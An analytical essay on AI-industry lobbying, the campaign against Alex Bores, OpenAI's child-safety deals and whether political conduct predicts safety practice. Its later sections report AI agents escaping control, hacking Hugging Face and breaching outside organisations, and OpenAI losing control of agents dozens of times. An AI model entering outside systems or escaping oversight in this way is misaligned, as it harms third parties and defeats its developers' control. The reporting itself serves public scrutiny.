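Leading the Future and its backers have often labeled critics without presenting facts about who funds them. The group called New York's RAISE Act "ideological and politically motivated legislation", according to Common Dreams. Josh Vlasto, who helps run the network, accused the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, of trying to "appease his ideologically motivated doomer supporters". Joe Lonsdale, a donor to the network who co-founded the data company Palantir, warned on CNBC of "Crazy populists". None of these phrases identifies a mistake in the bill or in anyone's reasoning, so the people described have nothing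 to rebut. Leading the Future also has supporters with strong beliefs about government, and calling them libertarians would not refute its case against state laws.

The network was in a poor position to lecture others on openness, given its nonprofit arm's unnamed donors and anonymous accounts. An accuser's secrecy is a reason to doubt that their real concern is transparency, though it doesn't make the accusation false.

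### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would oppose Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. The group soon pledged at least $10 million, according to Bores (2026). *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) reported that Bores predicted the attacks would have little to do with policy.

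He was wrong about the opening advertisement, which ran in December and attacked the RAISE Act directly. It claimed that the bill "hands AI to state regulators" and would create "a chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*, which quotes The Washington Post. The advertisement was one-sided, as campaign advertising is, but voters could compare it with the bill and Bores could answer it.

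The same advertisement also described Bores as "backed by groups funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried". A later mailer from Think Big, the network's committee for Democratic races, put the sum at more than $100,000, and TokenPost's *Think Big PAC Targets NY Congressional Candidate Alex Bores* reports that state filings confirm it. The claim therefore had some basis, but state filings cover Bores's Assembly campaigns, not his race for Congress, and Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. Voters who heard "backed by" in December 2025 could easily have thought the support was current. The committee also never explained why the donations counted against the safety bill.

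By late January, Think Big had moved on to Bores's career. It spent $326,000 on an advertisement about his years at Palantir, almost three times what it had spent on the first one, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). Think Big claimed that he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement) and "powering their deportations".

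City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026) reports that Bores worked at Palantir from November 2014 to March 2019 and by the end was one of a few people leading its federal work. Palantir had a contract with ICE throughout. Bores says he never worked on it, objected to it internally, and declined a request to add immigration work to a Justice Department contract. Vlasto responded by demanding that Bores disclose whether his products had served ICE. This suggests that Think Big did not know the answer when it told voters he had sold technology to the agency. Some current and former Palantir employees thought the advertisements misrepresented his record, according to *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores*.

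A fairer critic could have questioned Bores's account of his departure. He said in 2022 that he quit "when they made the decision to renew" the contract, but ICE renewed it in August 2019, months after he had left. His spokesperson explained that he had expected the renewal. He also stayed for about two years after public criticism of the contract began. Voters could reasonably care about this in a district where most of the candidates wanted to abolish ICE.

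The accusation in the Palantir advertisement was still irrelevant to the reason Leading the Future opposed him. The network did not exist to fight ICE, and it had taken money from Lonsdale, a Trump supporter and a founder of Palantir. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to the network's Republican committee, not to Think Big. That reply explains where the money went, but not whether the network was sincere in condemning Palantir. The advertisement fails the good-faith test on evidence and relevance, and the same attack would have worked against someone who had written a perfect AI bill.

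According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*, Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, while super PACs that favor AI safety spent more than $19 million supporting him. More than $13 million of that came from the Public First network, $3.3 million from a group funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen, and $2.5 million from a group backed by AI workers. Micah Lasher beat Bores 39% to 35% on June 23, 2026, with most of the votes counted.

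The attacks may not have decided the race. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman, the governor and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who put in at least $10 million. Bores's odds on prediction markets rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% on the day before the vote, perhaps because the attacks had made him famous. Lasher, who won, was not an ally of the industry either. He supported a national moratorium on building data centers and promised not to take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" involved.

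Defeating Bores was only part of the aim. "Bores just happened to be first, but he's not the last," Vlasto told The Washington Post. Other legislators could conclude that an AI bill might bring millions of dollars in advertising about their old jobs. This deterrent effect is the strongest reason to call the campaign hardball, and it would remain so even if all the campaign's claims about Palantir had been true.

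### Critics' accusations against companies

Bores fell short of the same standard on election night. He called Leading the Future's funders "a handful of oligarchs hellbent on preventing any regulation of their industry whatsoever". "A handful" was accurate, but the rest went too far, since Vlasto said that night that the group wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Bores could have argued that the framework would be weak, a specific charge that Vlasto could have answered. Bores also said the funders were "fueling Donald Trump". The Brockmans had given $25 million to Trump's political operation, so Bores had evidence, but in a Democratic primary the remark served the same purpose as Think Big's line about Bankman-Fried.

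Bores also faced a fair question about his own support. Transformer reported that Leading the Future ran advertisements attacking him for the help he received from rival super PACs. Anthropic indirectly funded the network that spent the most on him. Unlike the line about Bankman-Fried, this attack concerned current backers with a stake in AI law. Bores could partly answer it, because Anthropic had barred the use of its gifts in elections.

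His cease-and-desist letter about the Palantir advertisement is harder to judge. He sent it to Think Big and also to television stations, which could avoid legal trouble by dropping the advertisement without deciding whether it was true. A company that used the same pressure against a critic would deserve scrutiny. In his favor, he objected to a particular factual claim and also answered it publicly.

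Advocacy groups can be careless too. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, called Leading the Future a "Big Tech super PAC" and treated its hostility as a point in Bores's favor. But the main donors were a venture capital firm's founders and the Brockmans, not Google, Meta or Amazon, and billionaires' dislike of a bill doesn't make it good. The group also said the RAISE Act would protect people from chatbots that were "already claiming young people's lives". That is a stretch, since CNBC described the bill as dealing with serious misuse such as making biological weapons.

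Nathan Calvin's charge that OpenAI had tried to "gut" SB 53 is much easier to defend. "Gut" is a harsh word, but he was talking about a specific bill, Kwon was able to reply, and readers could check either man's account against OpenAI's letter to Governor Newsom.

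## What does cooperation with critics prove?

A developer that reaches an agreement with a critic may have taken the criticism seriously, or it may have found an easy way to end it. OpenAI's agreement with Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, probably involved both motives. OpenAI accepted much stricter rules on chatbots than it had first proposed. But the negotiations left out other child-safety groups, and the deal would have been hard to change later. The law that California passed instead was stricter in several ways.

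### From rival measures to a joint one

In 2025 Common Sense sponsored AB 1064, a California bill on companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. The bill would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual talk. Lobbyists for OpenAI and technology industry groups opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. In October Governor Newsom vetoed it and signed a milder bill, SB 243.

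Common Sense then proposed a ballot measure with similar restrictions. Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens' advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed a rival measure in December that largely copied SB 243. Under each measure, whichever got more votes would prevail. A voter who wanted to protect children could have voted for both and ended up with the weaker one. Critics called OpenAI's move manipulative.

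The two sides announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, on January 9, 2026. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense, said they had joined forces "rather than confuse voters with competing measures" (Common Sense Media, 2026). OpenAI withdrew its own measure and accepted age checks, independent audits and a ban on advertising aimed at children. Common Sense dropped its proposed bans on students' smartphones in schools and on minors using chatbots capable of erotic talk. Its announcement still described companion chatbots as "not safe for anyone under 18", so it conceded a protection it thought children needed.

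OpenAI deserves some credit for compromising. Jefferson Public Radio contrasts the deal with a 2020 campaign in which Uber, Lyft and other companies spent $200 million on a successful ballot measure to exempt themselves from a state employment law.

### The groups outside the deal

Common Sense had been lobbying for strong laws with other advocates, but it left them out of its talks with OpenAI. John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) called this the first alarm bell, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. CITED and Tech Oversight California wrote to legislators that the ballot measure defined harm too narrowly, covering "severe harms" but not the emotional distress that a chatbot might cause. Bennett also objected that later changes would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature. Senator Steve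 Padilla, who wrote SB 243, called the deal a significant breakthrough but agreed that legislators should handle the subject.

In a March letter, a wider coalition asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, said the measure would limit families' ability to sue. If so, it would have weakened existing law on that point, because SB 243 already allowed injured people to sue.

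OpenAI paid for the campaign. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had pledged $10 million, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*. Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition* describes OpenAI as the coalition's only funder as of April. None of these accounts mentions a payment to Common Sense.

The coalition also sought endorsements from child-safety groups around the country. The groups said nobody had told them that lawyers working for OpenAI had founded it, according to Futurism. The leader of one nonprofit described "a very grimy feeling" on finding out, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. The press could also get the relationship backward. *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, summarizes a television report in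 which OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition it was paying for.

A group that checked state filings could have found OpenAI in the committee's name, so "secret" is too strong a word for the funding. But few small nonprofits search campaign records before endorsing a child-safety proposal, and OpenAI's lawyers could easily have told them about the funding. The coalition therefore fell short of the honesty OpenAI asked of advocacy groups in June.

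### What became law

Common Sense and OpenAI halted the ballot campaign before it reached voters. On March 26 Common Sense endorsed new legislation that became SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT coached him. The bill was meant to build on the joint measure's framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Newsom signed it on September 10.

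| Subject | OpenAI's measure, December 2025 | Joint measure, January 2026 | Adam's Law, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Not among its reported terms | Required | Required, unless the company protects every user as a child |
| Independent audits | Not among its reported terms | Required, with reports to the attorney general | Required, but the attorney general must have cause to request a report |
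| Limits on use | A reminder every three hours that the chatbot is AI | Parents could set limits | One hour at a time and two hours a day, unless a parent changes this |
| Enforcement | Unclear | Attorney general | Public prosecutors, and lawsuits by harmed children or their parents |

The final column draws on CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), which includes the official digest, and National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

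The law went further than the January deal on family lawsuits and default time limits. That suggests Common Sense conceded more than it needed to, though its deal may have helped by showing that OpenAI would accept audits. The groups outside the deal also deserve credit, because if they had stayed quiet, the joint measure might have gone to voters, and a later legislature would have struggled to strengthen it.

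Companies also won concessions during the summer. The July draft required them to send every audit report to the attorney general and to notify a parent with an account linked to the child's when there was a substantial risk of any harm the bill covered. By the time the bill passed, the duty to notify applied to a credible threat of imminent self-harm or to self-harm the company knew about, according to Senator Steve Padilla's office in *A Victory for Children*. The final law also has provisions on chatbot memory for users aged 16 and over, which the committee's summary of the July draft does not mention.

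OpenAI probably wanted the change on memory. In an August 28 letter supporting the bill, OpenAI (2026) praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses of memory" and argued that memory helps ChatGPT apply safeguards consistently. It also wrote that the bill built on measures it had "long supported", which overstates its record, since its lobbyists had opposed AB 1064 the year before.

### Talks without a payment

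The negotiations over SB 1119 differ from the ballot campaign in that there is no sign that any company paid the advocates involved. The talks between OpenAI and its critics were indirect, however. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, worked with the bill's three authors, who were also working with families and children's groups. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that someone familiar with the talks described "moments of intense negotiation" but could not disclose which points caused them. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved".

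Forlini overstates the exemption in reporting that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the bill because it does not allow users under 18. A company that bars children must still check users' ages and publish a description of how it does so. The exemption is reasonable, since rules on children's accounts have little to regulate at a company that doesn't allow them, but its value depends on how well the age checks work. It also spares Anthropic most of the burden that the law puts on its competitors.

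The advocates kept their independence during these talks. Children Now and Encode supported the bill in July while asking legislators to strengthen it, and three other groups made their support conditional on amendments. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators made it less burdensome. Anyone could read these positions in the committee's analysis and compare them with the drafts. But open procedure does not guarantee a strict law. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53, which went through the same legislature, came out weaker after technology companies lobbied.

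### When a developer funds advocacy groups

Whether advocacy groups should accept company money is a hard question. They need to pay their staff, and a rule against accepting it would leave them dependent on a few wealthy donors. A grant can also support work that the company welcomes but does not control. But a group that hopes for another grant may soften its criticism without being asked, which is nearly impossible to observe from outside.

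No known condition limited what Common Sense or the coalition's endorsers could say. The condition on Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action concerned elections, not what the group could say. Public First Action was already an ally on regulation, so the gift did not buy off a critic, but it could still make the group reluctant to criticize Anthropic. A public statement from Public First Action that one of Anthropic's proposals was too weak would be good evidence of the group's independence.

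When a grant is public, people can discount what the recipient says, but an endorsement loses its value if the endorser did not know who was asking for it. The groups that backed OpenAI's coalition therefore had a stronger complaint than a group that knowingly accepts a grant, because they had lent their reputations without the information they needed to decide whether to.

### A test for real cooperation

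Five signs help to distinguish cooperation from a purchase of silence, and outsiders can check all of them:

1. The critic remains free to criticize the company, and does.
2. The terms are public, including any money and any limits on speech.
3. The resulting rule is at least as strict as the company's opening offer.
4. Affected groups outside the deal had a hearing before it became final.
5. The company keeps its side of the bargain afterward.

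The third sign is easy to meet, because a company can begin with an offer that changes almost nothing, as OpenAI did when it copied existing law. What the critic gave up also matters. Common Sense traded away its ban on minors' use of chatbots capable of erotic talk. Adam's Law instead requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent sexual content and romantic roleplay, so teenagers can keep using ChatGPT. OpenAI says that preserving their access is critical for learning, but it also has an obvious commercial interest in keeping them as users.

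| Sign | OpenAI's deal with Common Sense | Talks on SB 1119 | OpenAI's coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to criticize | Probably | Yes: supporters publicly asked for a stricter bill | Yes: at least two groups withdrew |
| Public terms | Partly: the text was public, but not how OpenAI's pledge would be spent | Partly: the drafts were public, the talks private | No: the outreach omitted the funder |
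| At least as strict as the opening offer | Yes | Yes, compared with OpenAI's December measure | Yes: it promoted the joint measure |
| Hearing for excluded groups | No | Yes | No |
| Company kept its side | Yes so far | Too early | Unclear |

Common Sense gets "probably" on the first sign because it criticized the industry when it backed the new bill, less than three months after the deal. In Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026), Steyer said legislators were doing "what the industry has refused to do", but the criticism did not name OpenAI. Fairplay, a children's group outside the deal, was much blunter. Its *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026) accused Sam Altman of offering "only half-measures" to quiet public outrage.

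OpenAI kept its side of the agreement in the sense that it dropped its rival measure and supported a stricter law when the joint measure failed. Supporting a popular bill that passed the Senate 39 to 0 took little sacrifice. Compliance with the law will be better evidence, but the new duties do not begin until July 1, 2027.

### Subpoenas for some critics, a deal for another

OpenAI announced its deal with Common Sense a few months after it subpoenaed other nonprofit critics. One explanation is that it was separating its opponents in a lawsuit from potential policy partners, as any large company might. The subpoenas arose from the Musk lawsuit, while Common Sense's dispute with OpenAI was about children and chatbots. Harsh criticism alone evidently did not lead to a subpoena, since Common Sense is not among the groups known to have received one, even though it had sponsored a bill that OpenAI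 fought and said that companion chatbots were too dangerous for minors.

The less charitable explanation is that OpenAI rewarded critics who had leverage and punished those who didn't. Common Sense had a ballot measure that could have seriously hurt OpenAI, so OpenAI negotiated. Encode and the Midas Project had no such leverage, and they received subpoenas. Other nonprofits could have concluded that making a deal was safer, even if nobody at OpenAI intended to send that message. The San Francisco Foundation doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because it also received a subpoena and is much larger than Encode.

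The sorting explanation accounts better for who received the subpoenas than for why they were so broad. OpenAI demanded Encode's documents on SB 53, for example. OpenAI isn't known to have sent legal demands to the groups that attacked its ballot measure in 2026, which counts slightly in its favor. But evidence gathering in the Musk case had closed by then, so it no longer had the same opportunity.

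Stronger evidence that OpenAI rewards critics who cooperate and punishes those who don't would be a deal that required silence, an offer to drop a subpoena in return for support, or a legal demand sent soon after a group refused to cooperate. None has come to light. OpenAI could reduce the suspicion by promising critics, whether or not they work with it, that it won't use lawsuits to seek their lobbying records.

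## Does hard political conduct predict how a company behaves on safety?

Nobody can yet say whether hard political conduct predicts how a company behaves on safety, because too few companies build frontier AI for a comparison to settle the question and the best-known safety ranking includes lobbying in its measure of safety. There is somewhat better evidence for the narrower suspicion that a company that gives partial accounts of its politics will also give partial accounts of its safety incidents, but most of that evidence comes from one company, OpenAI.

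### Four explanations

People who treat OpenAI's subpoenas as a warning about its safety work assume that the two are connected. Four explanations are possible, and each leads to different expectations.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause: the same leaders and incentives shape both | Companies that fight critics hardest also cut corners on safety, and both change together | Politics improving while safety gets worse, or the reverse |
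| Separate departments with separate cultures | Good testing and ugly politics in one company, with safety staff surprised by the politics | The same executives deciding both |
| Outside threat: companies play rough when someone threatens them | Hardball that starts with a lawsuit or a hostile bill and stops afterward, whatever the safety record | Hardball when nothing threatens the company |
| No relation | No lasting pattern across companies or years | A pattern that holds across many companies |

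A company's conduct can reflect both the threat it faces and its leadership. For example, a lawsuit may provoke its lawyers into aggressive tactics that more cautious leaders would have stopped.

The explanations also differ in what they imply for reform. If leaders who put growth first cause both problems, a company could replace its lobbyists without making its models any safer. Political conduct would still be a useful warning sign for outsiders, who can often see a lawsuit or an advertisement long before they can see inside a laboratory. If the departments are separate, political conduct is a poor warning sign, and a critic who relied on it would worry about the wrong companies.

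### Evidence from other industries

Researchers have studied lobbying and misconduct in industries with far more companies than AI has. *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection* (Frank Yu and Xiaoyun Yu, 2011) compared US companies' lobbying expenses between 1998 and 2004 with the large frauds that came to light in those years. Fraudulent companies spent 77% more on lobbying than honest ones, and 29% more during the fraud than at other times. Companies that lobbied kept their frauds hidden 117 days longer on average than those that didn't, and regulators were 38% less likely to catch them.

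The 29% figure is the most useful because it comes from comparing companies with themselves. A big company may both lobby more and have more opportunities for fraud, but size is unlikely to explain why the same company lobbies more during its fraud. The figure still doesn't establish whether the lobbying or the fraud came first. Managers might lobby to protect a fraud, or a period of rapid growth might encourage both. The study also covers only discovered frauds, so if lobbying helps to hide fraud, some of the most successful cases are missing.

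*Political Connections and SEC Enforcement* (Correia, 2014) found that companies with long-standing political ties, measured by campaign giving and lobbying, were less likely to face SEC action and paid lower penalties when they did. Counting violations can therefore mislead, since a politically active company may have a clean record only because regulators left it alone.

The study closest to the AI safety case is about nuclear power. *Flexing Muscle* (Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, 2005) proposes that companies give political money partly to show regulators that they are willing to fight. Its model predicts that large donors will comply less with the rules, yet inspectors will monitor them less. Data on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspections of privately operated reactors largely fitted the model. The United States has no similar inspectorate for frontier AI developers, so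 the mechanism could work there only through weaker channels, such as an attorney general's reluctance to sue.

Research on social responsibility gives a reason to doubt the motives behind companies' good works as well. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) found that large companies' charitable foundations gave more to charities in a congressional district after its representative joined a committee that mattered to the company. This is stronger evidence about cause than the fraud study provides, since a committee assignment changes the political value of a district without changing how much its charities need money. The paper estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving might be politically motivated, which implies that most of it had other motives.

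A high lobbying budget alone is weak evidence of how a company behaves. *Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying* (Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch, 2016) found that the companies with the highest and lowest greenhouse gas emissions lobbied more than those in the middle, presumably because both had a lot to gain or lose from climate policy. Anthropic's large lobbying bill could likewise fit a company with a good safety record or a bad one.

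All five studies measured money or connections, not hard political conduct, and a company can spend heavily on lobbying while treating its critics well. The studies give some reason to expect trouble from politically active companies in general, and a stronger reason to expect that their trouble will take longer to surface.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of AI developers' safety practices. Its July edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The institute's staff gathered public documents and sent each company a survey, which xAI did not answer. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score, where an A counts as 4.0 and a D as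 1.0.

These are the grades of the five American companies.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
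| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |

The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but its table gives a C, which is correct because a C+ starts at 2.3. No company scored well. The experts judged that even the three leaders had no explicit strategy for existential safety, which means preventing extreme harm from AI that people can no longer control.

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the Index, has a stake in the result. It campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, and OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which OpenAI also subpoenaed and which helped draft a bill that the Index covers. The institute says it chose experts with no conflicts of interest, which is hard to accept in her case. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether she marked OpenAI down. Companies also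 earn credit on one indicator for answering the institute's survey and on another for endorsing its 2025 statement on superintelligence.

If a grudge against OpenAI affected the institute's grades, the effect was small. OpenAI came second overall and first in risk assessment, where two experts singled out the breadth of its testing.

A more serious difficulty is that lobbying is one of the 37 indicators. The institute calls it "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations" and places it among the ten indicators on information sharing. The experts clearly used it, since they criticized OpenAI for its changing position on state bills and its connection to Leading the Future. The overall grades therefore partly reflect companies' political conduct, which makes comparing the two partly circular.

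Lobbying has little effect on the ranking. If the experts had weighted every indicator equally, it would account for a sixtieth of the overall score, though they were free to give it more. Removing the whole information-sharing area, which includes lobbying, does not change the order of the five companies. OpenAI's six area scores add up to about 13.7 and Google DeepMind's to about 12.1. Both got a B- for information sharing, so their scores there differ by less than 0.3, and OpenAI stays ahead without that area. The gaps between the other companies are also too large for removing one area to change their order.

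This calculation can't fully remove politics from the scores. An expert who disliked a company's lobbying may have unknowingly marked it lower on governance or existential safety. The experts also had imperfect information about politics. Their briefing listed OpenAI as having no public stance on SB 53, while the published comments criticized the company for opposing the bill. OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom for an exemption.

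### Promises, frameworks and disclosure

Two other studies do not cover lobbying. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their 2023 and 2024 promises to the Biden administration. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

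OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files that would let a thief run a trained model. Meta was one of 11 companies that scored zero on that commitment, though it publishes the weights of many of its models.

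OpenAI earned the top score in the period when it opposed SB 1047. That fits the explanation that separate departments handle politics and safety, or that the two are unrelated. But Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed about themselves, and they point out that a company may have kept a promise without publishing proof. A zero can therefore mean that a company failed to keep a promise or that it published nothing about it. A well-staffed communications department could also raise a company's score without making anything safer.

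*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at only 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores. The median score for having a dedicated executive responsible for risk was zero, while Anthropic scored 75%.

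Anthropic also leads the Index's section on frameworks, but the two results are not independent. The Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and her colleagues did their study. Both scores are also based on what companies wrote down, so a framework that promises a lot can score well even if the company later fails to keep it.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, which OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, accused the company of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cyber risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards to keep the model from acting against its operators' wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that it had meant to require those safeguards only for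 models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

The accuser had a grievance, but the dispute depends on OpenAI's own public text. The company's defense is possible but rather convenient, since OpenAI wrote the ambiguous rule and then chose the reading that allowed the release. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear, so an unclear framework protects the company that wrote it. The defense also resembles Kwon's description of the SB 53 letter as "harmonization", because in both cases OpenAI relied on a narrow reading of its own words.

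### The pause pledges

Anthropic made its most damaging change in the same month, February 2026. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had committed it to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic did not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued. One of the Index's experts replied that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

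Anthropic also announced its first gift to Public First Action that February, so it was funding a campaign for binding rules while loosening its own. A supporter would call this consistent, since a developer that thinks it can't stop alone has good reason to want a law that stops everyone. A skeptic would answer that Anthropic had won much of its reputation by promising what its rivals would not. Both views are reasonable, and neither helps someone infer a company's safety commitments from its political spending.

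OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their pledges too, according to the Future of Life Institute. This is a serious problem for any theory that hard political conduct predicts weak safety commitments, because all four companies weakened their pledges although their political conduct ranged from suing and subpoenaing to funding the campaign for regulation.

The shared movement is still good evidence for one version of the common-cause explanation. Competition put pressure on all the companies at once, and Anthropic used a similar argument about rivals to justify its political donation. But a cause that affects every company can't explain why one behaves worse than another.

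### Agents that entered outside systems

The institute stopped collecting evidence for the Index a few weeks before the worst incident on record, the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days hacking Hugging Face, so the grades don't reflect it. But the institute had already identified a related weakness. OpenAI had told it that outside testing of a model finished only after the model had been used widely inside the company, and the institute recommended testing before such use.

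California sued OpenAI over the attack on November 16. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), Rob Bonta makes several allegations that bear on how OpenAI treats the truth as well as on how it treats risk:

- OpenAI removed safeguards from its experimental models while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control and constant oversight.
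- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems.
- It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
- It has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has refused to give the state detailed information about all the incidents.

Bonta blames "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). If he is right, the same priorities could explain why the company fought its critics so hard, which would be the simplest version of the common-cause explanation. But he brings the complaint on "information and belief", he is an elected official with a reason to put his case strongly, and no court has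 ruled on his claims. The figure of 80 is OpenAI's own count of instances of lost control, not of confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general.

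He is partly right about the rest of the industry. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Days before California sued, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had separately sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They asked for a halt to further development, arguing that the companies could not control their systems. The Russian trade outlet Sostav mentions that case in *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* (2026). But the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents worked together, was much larger than any known incident involving the other companies.

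### Who disclosed faster?

Speed of disclosure is one of the few things outsiders can compare, and it doesn't favor Anthropic, the company with the more open politics. OpenAI announced its role on July 21, about a week after the attack ended. Anthropic announced its breaches about three months after the earliest of them, which happened in April.

The raw times aren't a fair measure of either company's candor. A company can't disclose what it hasn't noticed, so a breach that goes unnoticed for months is evidence of poor monitoring more than poor candor. OpenAI had little choice about disclosing, because its victim was a well-known company that had already detected the intrusion. A proper comparison would need four dates for every incident at every developer: when the agent got in, when the developer noticed, when it told the victim and when it told the public. Developers could publish those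 dates without revealing technical secrets, and legislators who want incident reports could require the dates.

OpenAI's dealings with the attorney general are a better test, because by then it knew about the incidents. Bonta's office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state served the investigative subpoena in September, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), or in October, according to IBTimes UK, so OpenAI had between a few weeks and two months to respond before the lawsuit.

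A company may object to a government subpoena, just as Encode objected to OpenAI's, and Kwon's argument that lawyers ask for everything and then negotiate also applies when OpenAI receives the demand. But the two refusals are not equal, because Encode was protecting confidential messages about legislation from a private company with an interest in the bill, while OpenAI was withholding information about a public danger from the official responsible for protecting the public. OpenAI had also said it was being transparent about the incidents. If Bonta's account is accurate, its public statements made it look much more cooperative than it was.

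### Why five companies cannot settle it

If someone ranked the five American developers by safety and again by political conduct, the two lists could match by chance. Five companies can be ranked in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders. If politics had nothing to do with safety, every order would be equally likely, and the probability of a perfect match would be 1 in 120.

Researchers usually use a two-sided test, which also counts an exact reversal, where the roughest company is the safest. They would have found that result just as interesting. The probability is then 2 in 120, or 1.7%, which is below the conventional 5% limit.

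Anything less than perfection fails. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks, which the formula squares and adds up. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. If the rankings match except that two neighbors trade places, those two each have a difference of 1, the squares add up to 2, and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Four orders score 0.9 and one scores 1, so five are at 0.9 or above. Another five are at −0.9 or below. The probability of a result at least as extreme as 0.9 is 10 in 120, or 8.3%.

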